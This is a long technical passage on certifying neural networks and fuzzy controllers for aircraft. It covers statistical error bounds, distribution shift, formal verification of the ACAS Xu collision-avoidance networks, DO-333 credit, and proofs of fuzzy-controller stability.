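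The second project, which ran until May 2021, used a system that looks for other aircraft in camera images. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) concentrated on the steps that the first project had left out, such as moving a network to the flight computer, and on explainability and safety assessment. They did not try to solve the problem of wide bounds, but they corrected a misleading passage in the first report by clarifying that developers should select their network without the test set. Developers who evaluate several networks on the test set need strict controls to keep the statistical guarantee valid.

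EASA then commissioned a two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), from Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues describe its three test cases in *MLEAP*. One network transcribed air traffic control instructions spoken in several accents, with a target word error rate of at most 10 per cent. Another looked for dents and lightning damage on aircraft, with a target of 95 per cent accuracy. The third replaced the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones.

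The bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones, which fits the arithmetic above. The team also found that networks with worse values on some measures of complexity generalise better. For critical functions, it recommended supplementing the bounds with statistical tests, simulation and an analysis of the remaining errors. The error analysis is particularly important because a network with 95 per cent accuracy could be missing one dent in twenty at random, or every dent of a certain kind.

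The team reviewed more than 80 publications and tools and identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative, but found no single method sufficient to measure either property. The methods it tried on speech data gave no useful results. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the project's full report, attributes this partly to the fact that judging either property objectively requires knowing the full range of conditions in service and how often each occurs. Weather records and flight plans can supply some of this information, but no record covers everything that may appear in front of a camera.

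### Correlated video frames

Hoeffding's formula assumes that the test images are independent, but video frames are not. A network that misidentifies a road as the runway in one frame will probably do so in the next. At ten frames per second, 72,500 frames are only about two hours of video, or about 60 approaches if each lasts two minutes.

The safe method is to count each approach as one sample and use the share of wrong frames as its error. With 60 independent approaches, the margin of error grows from 1 percentage point to 35. Developers can justify a smaller margin if they can show that errors last only a short time. If a typical error lasts 20 frames, the video counts as roughly 3,600 independent images, and the margin is about 4.5 points. Balduzzi and colleagues measured how long errors persisted in their landing aid, as this calculation requires. But rain or low sun can affect a whole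 approach, and several approaches to one airport on the same afternoon are hardly independent.

Video also causes trouble when developers divide their data into training and test sets. If they assign frames at random, a test frame may have been recorded only a tenth of a second before or after a training frame. The two sets share no frames, so they satisfy a literal reading of EASA's rule, but a network that has memorised the training frames will still do well in the test. Assigning whole flights to one set or the other avoids this. To find out how well the network performs at an unfamiliar airport, the developers have to keep all the images from some airports out of training.

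### Rare events and synthetic data

Representativeness and completeness can conflict. If one approach in a hundred takes place in snow, a representative test set of 72,500 images has about 725 with snow. A network that gets all of them wrong can still be right on 99 per cent of the set. If the developers add snow images until they make up half the set, they can measure the effect of snow properly, but the set no longer resembles normal service. The MLEAP team regards this kind of trade-off as unavoidable.

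For testing, developers can largely avoid the trade-off by testing snow separately, as with low sun on a wet runway, and weighting the result by how often snow occurs. If snow appears in 1 per cent of images in service, and the network is wrong on 10 per cent of those and 0.2 per cent of the others, the overall error rate is 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.2%, or about 0.3 per cent. This method works only for conditions that developers have anticipated, and it takes more data. A margin of one percentage point for snow alone requires 72,500 independent images with snow, and 20 such conditions require 1.45 million images.

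The network also needs enough training examples of a rare condition to learn it. The MLEAP team tried two ways of correcting unbalanced data for ACAS Xu, but neither clearly improved generalisation.

Developers can fill gaps in the data with altered copies of real images or with images from a simulator. A hundred cropped versions of one photograph may help in training, but they don't count as independent tests. Simulated images can be independent of one another, and they are the obvious choice for approaches that are too dangerous to fly. EASA prefers real test data and suggests synthetic data as a supplement, for example at or beyond the limits of normal flight.

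As with simulated flight hours, the result depends on how closely the simulator matches reality:

real error rate ≤ error rate in simulation + statistical margin + difference between simulation and reality.

More images shrink only the statistical margin. To estimate the last term, the developers have to compare the network's results on real and simulated images of the same conditions. With 5,000 independent real images, they know the real error rate to within about 4 percentage points, so they cannot show that the real and simulated error rates differ by less than that. The empty cells of Daedalean's data set had no real images to compare, so the developers would have to assume that the simulator is as accurate there as elsewhere.

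### When conditions change after approval

A bound on a network's error rate applies only to the conditions from which the test data came. After approval, an airport may install different runway lights, or the manufacturer may replace a camera that is no longer available. The error rate can then change even though the network has not. Engineers call the change in inputs "distribution shift", and EASA calls the resulting loss of accuracy "model drift".

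A shift can occur even if every individual condition is familiar. Suppose an airline buys an aircraft with the runway network described above and flies it mainly in the far north, where 30 per cent of approaches take place in snow. The overall error rate rises from 0.3 to 3.1 per cent. The network is as accurate in snow as it was before, and every input lies within the ODD. A check that looks only for inputs outside the ODD would therefore miss the shift.

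In general, the error rate can rise by as much as the share of inputs that has changed. In this example that share is 29 per cent, so the error rate could have risen by up to 29 percentage points, far more than it did. EASA wants developers to look for drift in data recorded in service, and to assess the effects before they reuse a network in a new application or ODD. Recorded inputs can reveal a shift quickly, but to measure the new error rate, someone has to supply the correct answers.

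### A statistical certificate for black-box models

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that regulators set a maximum failure probability for an AI system and the range of disturbances it has to withstand. Developers would then show statistically that the system stays below that limit, using two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which need only the network's inputs and outputs. Levy and Perl modelled the proposal on aviation but intend it for AI in general.

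RoMA starts from one input that the network classifies correctly and alters it at random many times. For each altered version, it records the highest score that the network gives to a wrong answer. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution and, if they don't, tries to transform them so that they do. From this distribution, it calculates the probability that a wrong answer will score above a chosen threshold. gRoMA repeats this for many inputs, averages the results and uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate a margin of error.

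In an earlier comparison on ACAS Xu networks with 300 neurons, RoMA's estimates differed by less than 1 per cent from an exact calculation and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. The proposal's main example is an automatic braking system for cars with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. Levy and Perl explain how a developer would certify it, but give no measured results.

The normal distribution is the most doubtful assumption at such a low limit. Suppose the wrong answer's scores average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a score above 0.5 counts as a failure. The failure threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so a normal distribution gives a failure probability of about 10⁻⁹. But if one alteration in a million, perhaps a reflection in an unlucky place, raises the score to 0.9, the true probability is about a thousand times higher. A sample of 1,000 alterations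 has only a 0.1 per cent chance of including such a case, so the test for normality would almost certainly not detect the problem. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the method can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and certify an unsafe system.

The earlier comparisons are too coarse to show whether the estimates are accurate at the 10⁻⁹ level. In a test on a language model, RoMA estimated a robustness of 94.44 per cent when the true value was 94.61 per cent. The estimate was close, but the error of 0.0017 is more than a million times larger than 10⁻⁹.

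Sample size is another obstacle. To reduce Hoeffding's margin to 10⁻⁹ with 99 per cent confidence, gRoMA would need about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ starting images. A computer that processed a million per second would need about 84,000 years. Levy and Perl note that the inequality is conservative and that developers can calculate the required sample size in advance, but they do not calculate it for their own example.

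The certificate would also leave out errors on undisturbed images, because gRoMA assesses only images that the network already classifies correctly. A network that misses 5 per cent of pedestrians in undisturbed images could still get an excellent score, so the developers would have to measure those errors separately and add them. They would also have to convert the probability per image into one per hour. At 30 images per second, an hour contains 108,000 images, so if every wrong answer counted as a failure, the limit per image would be about 10⁻¹⁴.

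A less demanding limit, such as a margin of one percentage point with 99 per cent confidence, requires about 26,500 independent images. A developer could collect that many and use them to compare how well two versions of a network perform in glare or with a scratched lens.

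## Proving properties of a neural network

A statistical test can put an upper bound on how often a network fails, but it doesn't identify which inputs cause the failures. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model or program has a stated property for every input in a stated range. A frozen network suits this approach because it is a fixed formula, which people can reason about without trying its inputs one by one.

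### The verification question

Verifying a property of a neural network means determining whether its output lies in a set Y of permitted outputs for every input in a given set X. For the two-neuron network that compares airspeeds, X might contain all pairs of readings between 0 and 1 (in hundreds of knots, say), and Y all outputs up to 1.5.

Most tools search for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lies outside Y. If they find one, the property is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. If they prove that none exists, the property holds for all of X, including untested inputs.

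Kwiatkowska and Zhang, in *When to Trust AI*, distinguish between sound and complete methods. A sound method never reports that a false property is true. A complete method also never returns "unknown". Soundness matters more for certification, because an "unknown" result only causes delay, while a false proof could allow a dangerous network into an aircraft.

### Bounds and case splitting

Over-approximation methods calculate a range that is certain to contain every possible output but may be wider than the true range. The simplest of them, interval arithmetic, computes lower and upper bounds for each layer from the bounds of the previous layer. The airspeed network computes y = h1 + h2, with h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x2 − x1).

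If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h1 lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of h2, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove that y ≤ 1.5, although the property is true. The intervals allow h1 and h2 to be 1 at the same time, but x1 would then have to be both larger and smaller than x2.

Exact methods avoid this by splitting the problem into cases:

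- If x1 ≥ x2, then h1 = x1 − x2 and h2 = 0, so y = x1 − x2 ≤ 1.
- If x1 < x2, then h1 = 0 and h2 = x2 − x1, so y = x2 − x1 ≤ 1.

Every pair of readings belongs to one of these cases, so y ≤ 1, which also proves y ≤ 1.5. Within each case, the network only adds and multiplies by fixed numbers, with no max function, and fast algorithms for such linear problems have existed for decades. The difficulty is the number of cases, because each neuron can be on or off. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

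Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. For any s between −1 and 1, max(0, s) is at most (s + 1)/2, the straight line that joins its two end points. Therefore h1 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (x2 − x1 + 1)/2. Adding these cancels x1 and x2 and gives y ≤ 1. Unlike the intervals, the lines capture the two neurons' dependence on the same inputs. They are still approximations. At s = 0, for example, the line gives an upper bound of 0.5, although the neuron gives 0. This slack accumulates in a deep network, so most leading tools use branch and bound, in which they calculate linear bounds, split the problem where the bounds are too loose, and calculate them again.

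A proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. The network with the wrong sign, y = h1 − h2, passed a test with full structural coverage and also satisfies y ≤ 1.5. Checking y ≥ 0 exposes the fault, because the input (0, 1) gives y = −1.

### How a collision-avoidance table became 45 networks

ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for drones, is the standard test case for these methods. It belongs to the ACAS X family, the planned successor to the TCAS equipment on today's airliners. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance, weighing the risk of collision against needless alerts, and stored the results in a table.

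The table is too big for the memory of current flight computers. According to Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the raw results take up hundreds of gigabytes. Even after the designers reduced the horizontal table by a factor of about 180, it exceeds 2 gigabytes, while the latest flight management computers from GE Aerospace have 512 megabytes of memory.

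Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examines a prototype made up of 45 networks, which together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values). It has 300 neurons and takes five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

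Earlier certification work on collision avoidance included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks, which also produce outputs for all the inputs between the simulated ones.

### What Reluplex proved and refuted in 2017

Reluplex was the first tool that could answer such questions for networks of this size. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex treats the values before and after each max function as separate variables and at first allows them to be inconsistent. It then fixes the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a neuron into its "on" and "off" cases only after five fixes have failed to resolve it. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to determine all the others.

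Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties. Property 3 requires that "clear of conflict" never has the best score when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. They proved this for all 42 networks they checked, in about eight hours in total. Property 1 limits the score of "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. They proved it for 41 of the 45 networks, at an average of 2.7 hours each, and ran out of time on the other four.

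Property 2 states that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option in the same situation. Reluplex found counterexamples for 35 of 36 networks. The team later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. The mistake was therefore in the property. A counterexample to property 8 revealed a real fault, because the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the team expected retraining to correct it.

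All the completed proofs and refutations together took about ten days of computing. Katz and colleagues also showed why nobody can expect a method that is always fast: the verification question is NP-complete for networks of this kind. The proof relies on the fact that neurons can imitate logic. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)

is 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, so it computes "a or b or c". To combine several such conditions with "and", one adds up their results and requires the sum to equal the number of conditions. In this way, any logic puzzle of a famously hard type can be written as a question about a network. A tool that quickly answered every question about networks would also quickly solve every such puzzle, and no known algorithm can do that. The result concerns the worst case, however, and a particular network may be much easier.

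### How far the tools have come

The running times from 2017 are out of date. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition in which three tools answered all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. One of them was PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List. The table compares its times, which exclude start-up, with those of Reluplex for the six properties that concern a single network.

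| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Strong right if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | Proved, 5.4 hours | Proved, 3.2 seconds |
| 6. Clear of conflict if the intruder is far enough away | Proved, 50 hours | Proved, 10.3 seconds |
| 7. No strong turn if vertical separation is large | No answer | Refuted, 1.8 seconds |
| 8. Clear of conflict or weak left if vertical separation is large and the last advisory was weak left | Refuted, 11 hours | Refuted, 1.4 seconds |
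| 9. Strong left if an intruder is nearby, even after weak right | Proved, 28 hours | Proved, 2.1 seconds |
| 10. Clear of conflict if the intruder is far away | Proved, 5.5 hours | Proved, 1.6 seconds |

Faster hardware explains only part of this. PyRAT ran on a machine with a graphics processor, but nnenum, a tool that used only ordinary processors, proved property 1 for each of the 45 networks in less than 80 seconds.

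Eleven teams entered 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026, up from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, correctly answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. The runner-up, Vibecheck, answered 3,108 with no recorded errors, although its two developers had built it in two months with an AI coding agent.

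Levy and Perl argue for statistical certificates partly because they consider formal verification intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. This is out of date as a general limit. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in a set for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Each property concerns small changes to a single image, some to one pixel and others to all 150,528 colour values. The same tool resolved only 38 of 60 questions about much smaller image networks, which the organisers had chosen to be difficult. Size is therefore less of an obstacle than it was, but nobody can guarantee in advance that a tool will reach an answer for a given network.

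Levy and Perl also object that these methods need access to the network's weights. That is a serious obstacle for an outsider trying to check a commercial model, but an aircraft manufacturer can normally supply the weights of its own network.

One set of questions in the competition comes from Collins Aerospace, which also studied formal methods with EASA. Its three networks estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical component from sensor readings. Some properties require the estimate to stay within a given range for certain inputs, and others require it to move in the expected direction when readings change. Seven tools answered all 62 questions, proving 45 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 17. Computing time is therefore no longer the main obstacle for a small avionics network with numerical inputs.

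### Proofs about the network and the aircraft together

All these proofs concern a single answer from the network, but a series of reasonable answers can still end in a collision. If a network alternates between advising weak left and weak right turns every second, the aircraft flies almost straight. Katz and colleagues left open whether following the networks' advice avoids collisions.

Closed-loop verification addresses this by adding a model of how the aircraft moves. The tool starts with a set of possible situations, calculates which situations the aircraft could reach a moment later, and repeats the calculation from those.

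Suppose a neural network keeps an aircraft at a set height. Once a second, it reads the height error e, in metres, and commands a change in height c, so that the next error is e + c. If c is proved to lie within 1 metre of −0.5e whenever e is between −10 and 10, then the next error lies within 1 metre of 0.5e. An error that starts anywhere in that range is between −6 and 6 after one second, between −4 and 4 after two, and eventually very close to the range from −2 to 2. The aircraft therefore stays within 10 metres of its set height, even if the command differs from −0.5e by a metre every second. Showing that command errors of this size are harmless requires a model of how the aircraft responds, as well as the proof about the network.

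The calculation must keep track of how c depends on e. With plain intervals, e lies between −10 and 10 and c between −6 and 6, so their sum lies between −16 and 16. This interval extends beyond the range for which the bound on c holds, so the proof fails after one step, although the real error is shrinking. The same loss of information occurred in the two-neuron network, but here it can recur at every step of the flight.

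ACAS Xu is harder still, because each advisory determines which network gives the next one. Ten steps with five possible advisories each allow almost 10 million sequences, so tools have to merge similar ones. The model also has to include wind, delays in responding and the intruder's possible maneuvers. A proof that assumes the intruder flies straight does not cover an intruder that turns.

Researchers have completed such proofs for HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems. In HCAS, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues also cite a comparison of several methods for air-to-air collision avoidance, which found that no existing tool is both complete and scalable. The field is also smaller, with only four tools taking part in the 2026 competition for closed loops.

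### Properties that nobody can write down

Collision avoidance is unusually well suited to proof because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, and the original table supplies the correct answers. For a function that finds the runway in a camera image, the set X would have to contain all images that show a runway. Nobody can define that set in pixels, which is also why the chain of traceability breaks.

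Researchers usually prove local robustness. A network is locally robust at a given image if its answer stays the same for every image that differs from the given one by at most ε in each pixel. Such a proof rules out adversarial examples within ε of that image.

Local robustness does not guarantee correct answers, since a network that answers "runway" to every image is perfectly robust. Each proof also covers only one image and certain changes to it, which may be tiny. In one set of properties from the 2026 competition, the camera moves by as little as 0.01 mm or turns by as little as 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties in that set, but vibration alone will move a camera on an aircraft much further than that.

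One response is to describe the images with a second network. In a benchmark for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway, a generator network produces the camera image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network with only four inputs. Engineers can then write a property such as "for every position and heading in this range, the steering command stays within these limits". Several tools solved all 60 problems of this kind. But the proofs apply only to generated images, so someone still has to show that the generator covers what a real camera would record.

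Another response is to combine proof with statistics. One image classifier correctly classified 83.5 per cent of 10,000 small test photographs. For 66.0 per cent of the photographs, its developers could also prove that no change of up to 2 steps on the 255-step brightness scale would alter the correct answer. If the photographs are independent and played no part in training, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 2.7 percentage points, with a one-in-a-million chance that the true figure lies outside it. At least 63 per cent of similar photographs should therefore get a correct answer that changes this small cannot alter.

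This covers both correctness and robustness, and it extends beyond the tested images. But the percentages are far too low for a critical function, and they fall quickly as the changes get larger. For changes of up to 8 steps, a network of the same design reached 57.2 per cent accuracy and 35.5 per cent with proof.

### Rounding errors and faulty proofs

Most verification methods treat the numbers in a network as exact, but the flight computer rounds them, sometimes differently from the training computer. Verification tools round too. To save time, Katz and colleagues used ordinary floating-point arithmetic in Reluplex. They checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it if it exceeded a millionth, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

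One of Reluplex's verdicts may have been wrong. Judging by the order of the questions in the 2026 competition, property 2 holds for two of the 36 networks, but Reluplex found only one. The competition may instead have worded the property slightly differently.

Ladner and colleagues describe a related problem with counterexamples. If an output is extremely close to the limit, it may violate the property on one computer and satisfy it on another. The competition's organisers therefore check all counterexamples with the same program on specified hardware. This makes the competition reproducible, but the same check could still give a different result on another computer.

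A safety margin solves much of this. The proof that y ≤ 1 leaves a margin of 0.5 below the required limit of 1.5. If the installed network never differs from the exact formula by more than 0.01, its output cannot exceed 1.01. The developers must then prove this 0.01 bound for all inputs, not just measure the difference on samples as Valot and colleagues did for their helicopter networks. Tools are beginning to make this possible. The competition's new format allows problems that involve two networks at once, and α,β-CROWN solved all 50 problems in a set that appears to compare ACAS Xu networks with each other. PyRAT's developers state that their tool accounts for rounding when it runs on ordinary processors.

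No margin can remove every borderline case in a system that chooses between advisories. Some inputs will give "weak left" and "clear of conflict" almost equal scores, and rounding may determine which one the system chooses. The designers have to make sure that either advisory would be safe for those inputs.

Verification tools also contain ordinary programming errors. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. Anyone can detect a wrong counterexample by running the network on it, but a wrong proof is much harder to spot, so the organisers include some questions with known answers. In the longer term, they want each tool to write out its proof in a form that a separate program can check. That program could be far simpler than the tool, so engineers would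 have much less code to trust.

### What credit DO-333 gives

DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, lets an applicant replace some reviews and tests with proof. RTCA and EUROCAE published it in 2011 with conventional software in mind. The applicant has to state the requirement and the model in a notation with a precise mathematical meaning, use a sound method and justify every assumption. Any tool whose output replaces a review or test normally needs qualification, which is evidence that engineers can rely on it for that purpose. Some tests on the flight computer are still necessary, because a proof about a model does not show that the hardware runs the model correctly.

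A frozen network can meet several of these conditions, because it is already a precise formula and a requirement such as property 3 is easy to state mathematically. An applicant could reasonably ask for credit for a proof that the network meets the requirement throughout the stated range. The soundness condition would exclude some of the competition's tools. SobolBox, for example, searches for violations and reports that a property holds if it finds none. Its developer calls this verdict "high-confidence but unsound". Qualification may be the harder condition to meet, given the number of wrong answers.

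DO-333 is much harder to apply when proof is meant to replace all testing. Structural coverage then no longer makes sense, and the applicant has to show other things instead, including that the set of requirements is complete. Completeness matters because a proof, like a test, cannot reveal behaviour that no requirement covers.

The airspeed network's single requirement, that y equals the distance between the readings, is complete because it specifies the output for every input. Splitting into cases by which input is larger proves that the network meets it. The ten ACAS Xu properties are far from complete. Five of them apply to the network for aircraft that have already lost vertical separation and whose last advisory was "clear of conflict". Together, these five properties cover less than 0.1% of that network's input range by volume. Volume is a poor measure of importance, since the properties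 concentrate on revealing situations, but the network could give any advice in the rest of the range without violating these five properties.

The original table could serve as a complete requirement at the points it lists. According to Christensen and colleagues, formal methods have provided strong guarantees for selected properties but not for agreement with the whole table. A proof of full agreement would fail anyway, because the networks get a few per cent of the entries wrong, and designers have to store the correct answers for those separately. A vision network has no such table. Its developers could use DO-333 to support individual claims, such as robustness around certain images, but not to show that the network has no unintended behaviour.

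## Fuzzy controllers: what can be certified and what is hard

The Future Aviation Safety Team listed fuzzy logic alongside neural networks, but how hard a fuzzy controller is to certify depends largely on whether people or an algorithm set the details of its rules.

### From a measurement to a command

Suppose a fuzzy controller holds an aircraft's nose at a chosen angle by moving the elevator, a control surface on the tail. The controller's input is the error in the angle, scaled from −1 to 1, and its output is an elevator deflection in degrees.

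The engineer first defines three sets of errors, called "negative", "zero" and "positive". Each has a triangular membership function, which is 1 at its peak and falls in a straight line to 0 at the neighbouring peaks. The peaks are at −1, 0 and 1. An error of 0.3 therefore belongs to "zero" to the degree 0.7 and to "positive" to the degree 0.3. Three rules link the sets to outputs:

- If the error is negative, the deflection is −10 degrees.
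- If the error is zero, the deflection is 0 degrees.
- If the error is positive, the deflection is 10 degrees.

Each rule counts to the degree that its condition is true. The last step, called defuzzification, turns the results into one command, here by taking their weighted average:

(0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10) / (0.7 + 0.3) = 3 degrees.

For any error e between −1 and 1, this controller outputs 10e, which a single multiplication could also compute. Fuzzy control becomes more useful with more sets and inputs, because the engineer can then shape the response.

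Suppose the controller also measures how fast the error is changing, d, and uses the same three sets for it. Each rule now has two conditions, and the controller multiplies their degrees of membership to get the rule's weight. If one input is positive and the other is zero, the deflection is 10 degrees. If both are positive, it is 15, and if both are zero, it is 0. With e and d both at 0.3, the "both zero" rule has a weight of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, the two mixed rules have 0.21 each, and the "both positive" rule has 0.09. The output is 0.21 × 10 + 0.21 × 10 + 0.09 × 15 = 5.55 degrees. Wherever both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output is 10e + 10d − 5ed.

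In *Fuzzy Logic Controller Stability Analysis Using a Satisfiability Modulo Theories Approach*, Arnett, Cook and colleagues built a controller of this type with seven sets for each of two inputs. It has 49 rules, and the peaks of the sets divide the input space into 36 regions, each with its own short formula like the one above.

### Why conventional approval is open to it

A fuzzy controller with fixed rules and curves is a deterministic function. Its rules can serve as low-level requirements in the traceability chain, because a control engineer can justify or reject each one. The positions of the peaks form a small table of parameters, which developers can review entry by entry. A controller with triangular sets, multiplication and a weighted average is a lookup table that interpolates between its entries, and avionics engineers have long used such tables.

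Structural coverage is as uninformative for this program as for a neural network, but testers can more usefully count the rules and regions they have tested. At a combination of peaks, exactly one rule applies, and it applies fully, so a test there checks that rule alone. For the controller with 49 rules, 49 such tests plus one in each of the 36 regions would make a reasonable set. If a test fails, the tester knows which rules to check.

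The output also always stays within the range set by the rules that apply. If every rule commands between −10 and 10 degrees, no mixture of them can command 11. A reviewer can establish this limit by reading the rule table, whereas a developer of a neural network would need a verification tool to establish one.

DO-178C therefore does not seem to rule out a fixed fuzzy controller with hand-written rules. But these advantages depend on the design. If the membership curves are bell-shaped and never reach zero, every rule affects every output, so no test can isolate a single rule.

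### Gaps, conflicts and too many rules

A rule base is complete if at least one rule applies to every possible input. If the engineer narrows the sets so that "zero" ends at 0.5 and "positive" starts at 0.6, no rule applies at an error of 0.55, and the weighted average becomes zero divided by zero. Triangular sets that reach to the neighbouring peaks prevent such gaps if there is a rule for every combination of sets.

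Gaps can also occur in the conventional logic around a fuzzy controller. *A Fuzzy Logic Approach for Separation Assurance and Collision Avoidance* (Cook, Arnett and Cohen, 2017) describes a system for small drones in which ordinary if-then logic chooses the manoeuvre and a fuzzy controller sets the rate of turn. During development, a verification tool found a case in which two drones met head-on, with one offset from the other's nose by 0.000000000000005 degrees. One drone turned left and the other right, which put them on the same side. The logic had omitted the end point of a range of angles. Random simulation would almost never have hit that point.

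A rule base is consistent if its rules do not contradict each other. Contradictions are dangerous because averaging the rules' outputs hides them. If an obstacle is straight ahead and one rule commands a turn of 10 degrees to the left while another commands 10 degrees to the right, the average is zero and the aircraft flies into the obstacle. A program can find rules with identical conditions and different outputs, but conflicts between rules with different conditions are harder to find. When a drone in the system by Cook and colleagues meets several others at once, it calculates a turn for each and averages the turns. Opposite turns could cancel each other out, and the team's proofs cover only pairs of drones.

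The number of rules grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With seven sets per input, two inputs need 49 rules and four need 7⁴ = 2,401. Reviewers cannot check 2,401 rules as carefully as 49, especially when up to 16 apply at once. Automated tests could still cover every combination of set peaks and the 1,296 regions between them, but they would show only that the code matches the rules, not that the rules are sensible.

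Engineers can avoid most of this growth with a fuzzy tree, in which small fuzzy systems feed their results into others. Two systems that take two inputs each, and a third that combines their results, need 3 × 49 = 147 rules instead of 2,401. But the tree can represent fewer functions, because the third system receives only one number for each pair of inputs. To keep the tree readable, the engineer also has to give each of these numbers a definite meaning, such as "urgency of the climb".

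### Readable rules and tuned curves

A fuzzy controller's behaviour depends on its membership functions as well as its rules. Suppose somebody tunes the single-input elevator controller by moving the peak of "zero" from 0 to 0.2 and adjusting the neighbouring triangles to match. The three rules stay the same, but an error of 0 now belongs to "negative" to the degree 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17, so the controller commands −1.7 degrees when there is nothing to correct. At an error of 0.1, it commands −0.8 degrees, which is in the wrong direction.

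The output also depends on how the controller defines "and". Many fuzzy controllers take the smaller of the two degrees instead of multiplying them. In the example with both inputs at 0.3, this makes the four weights 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, and raises the output from 5.55 to 6.6 degrees. A reviewer therefore needs to approve the curves and the method of combination as well as the rules.

### What proofs have shown

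Formal verification suits fuzzy controllers of this restricted type well, because they consist of a known number of short formulas. Arnett and colleagues tested this on a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. They used Z3, a Microsoft program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, to look for any state in which the pendulum was leaning and falling one way while the motor pushed it further that way. Z3 proved that no such state exists in any of the 36 regions. When the team deliberately inserted a bad rule, Z3 found the region it affected.

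Cook and colleagues proved that their fuzzy controllers always turn a drone in the intended direction. One of their published formulas is simple enough to check by hand. For a drone that is to pass in front of an intruder crossing from right to left, it amounts to

turn = [1 + s(1 − 4h)] / 2,

where 1 stands for the fastest turn. The intruder's relative heading is h, as a fraction of a full circle, and is always below 0.5 here. The value of s rises from 0 to 1 as the intruder gets closer and closes faster. Since 4h is less than 2 and s is at most 1, the product s(1 − 4h) stays above −1, so the turn is always positive.

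The same formula can make the drone turn less sharply as an intruder gets closer, and the proof does not cover this. If the intruder is nearly head-on (h = 0.45) and closing at the maximum speed, the command falls from 50 per cent of the fastest turn at 185 metres to 30 per cent at 93 metres and 23 per cent at 62 metres. The cause is the middle of three rules, which commands no turn for a head-on intruder that is close and fast. The team noticed that the turns were too weak, especially in head-on encounters, and multiplied the collision avoidance commands by 1.58. All the test encounters between two drones then ended without a collision, though the smallest distance was 60.8 metres and anything below 60 counted as a collision.

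A neural network could have the same fault, but here a reviewer can find it in a table with three rows.

In larger simulations, the drones had two collisions in 25,116 flight hours, or about 8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. (Cook and colleagues give the rate as 7.96 × 10⁻¹⁵, which must be a misprint.) Both times, two drones flying side by side turned away from each other and lost sight of each other, because their sensors only faced forward. With no memory of the other aircraft, each returned to its course and turned back towards it. They repeated this until they were too close to avoid a collision. With a second layer of protection that separated drones earlier, there were no collisions in 9,277 hours, but even at the original rate there would be a 48 per cent chance of no collisions in that time.

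### Stability and the model of the aircraft

A controller is stable if disturbances die out or at least stay small. Engineers have standard ways to prove this for linear controllers, whose output is a sum of fixed multiples of the inputs. A fuzzy controller is generally nonlinear, so it needs other methods. *Systematic design and stability analysis of a fuzzy logic controller* suggests that the lack of a definite stability analysis may be the main reason people hesitate to use fuzzy controllers in critical applications.

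The most common method for proving stability comes from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. The engineer looks for a quantity V, similar to energy, that is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If V never increases, its starting value limits how far the system can move from the target. If V always decreases, the system returns to the target.

For the elevator controller with one input, let V be the square of the error. Suppose each degree of elevator reduces the error by 0.08 within a second. The command is 10e, so the next error is e − 0.8e = 0.2e. V falls to 4 per cent of its value every second, so the controller is stable. At twice the airspeed, the aerodynamic forces are about four times as large, and each degree reduces the error by 0.32. The next error is then e − 3.2e = −2.2e. An error of 0.3 becomes −0.66 and then 1.45, so the controller is unstable, although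 none of its rules or curves have changed. A proof of stability therefore always covers a controller together with a model of the aircraft, and it is only as reliable as that model.

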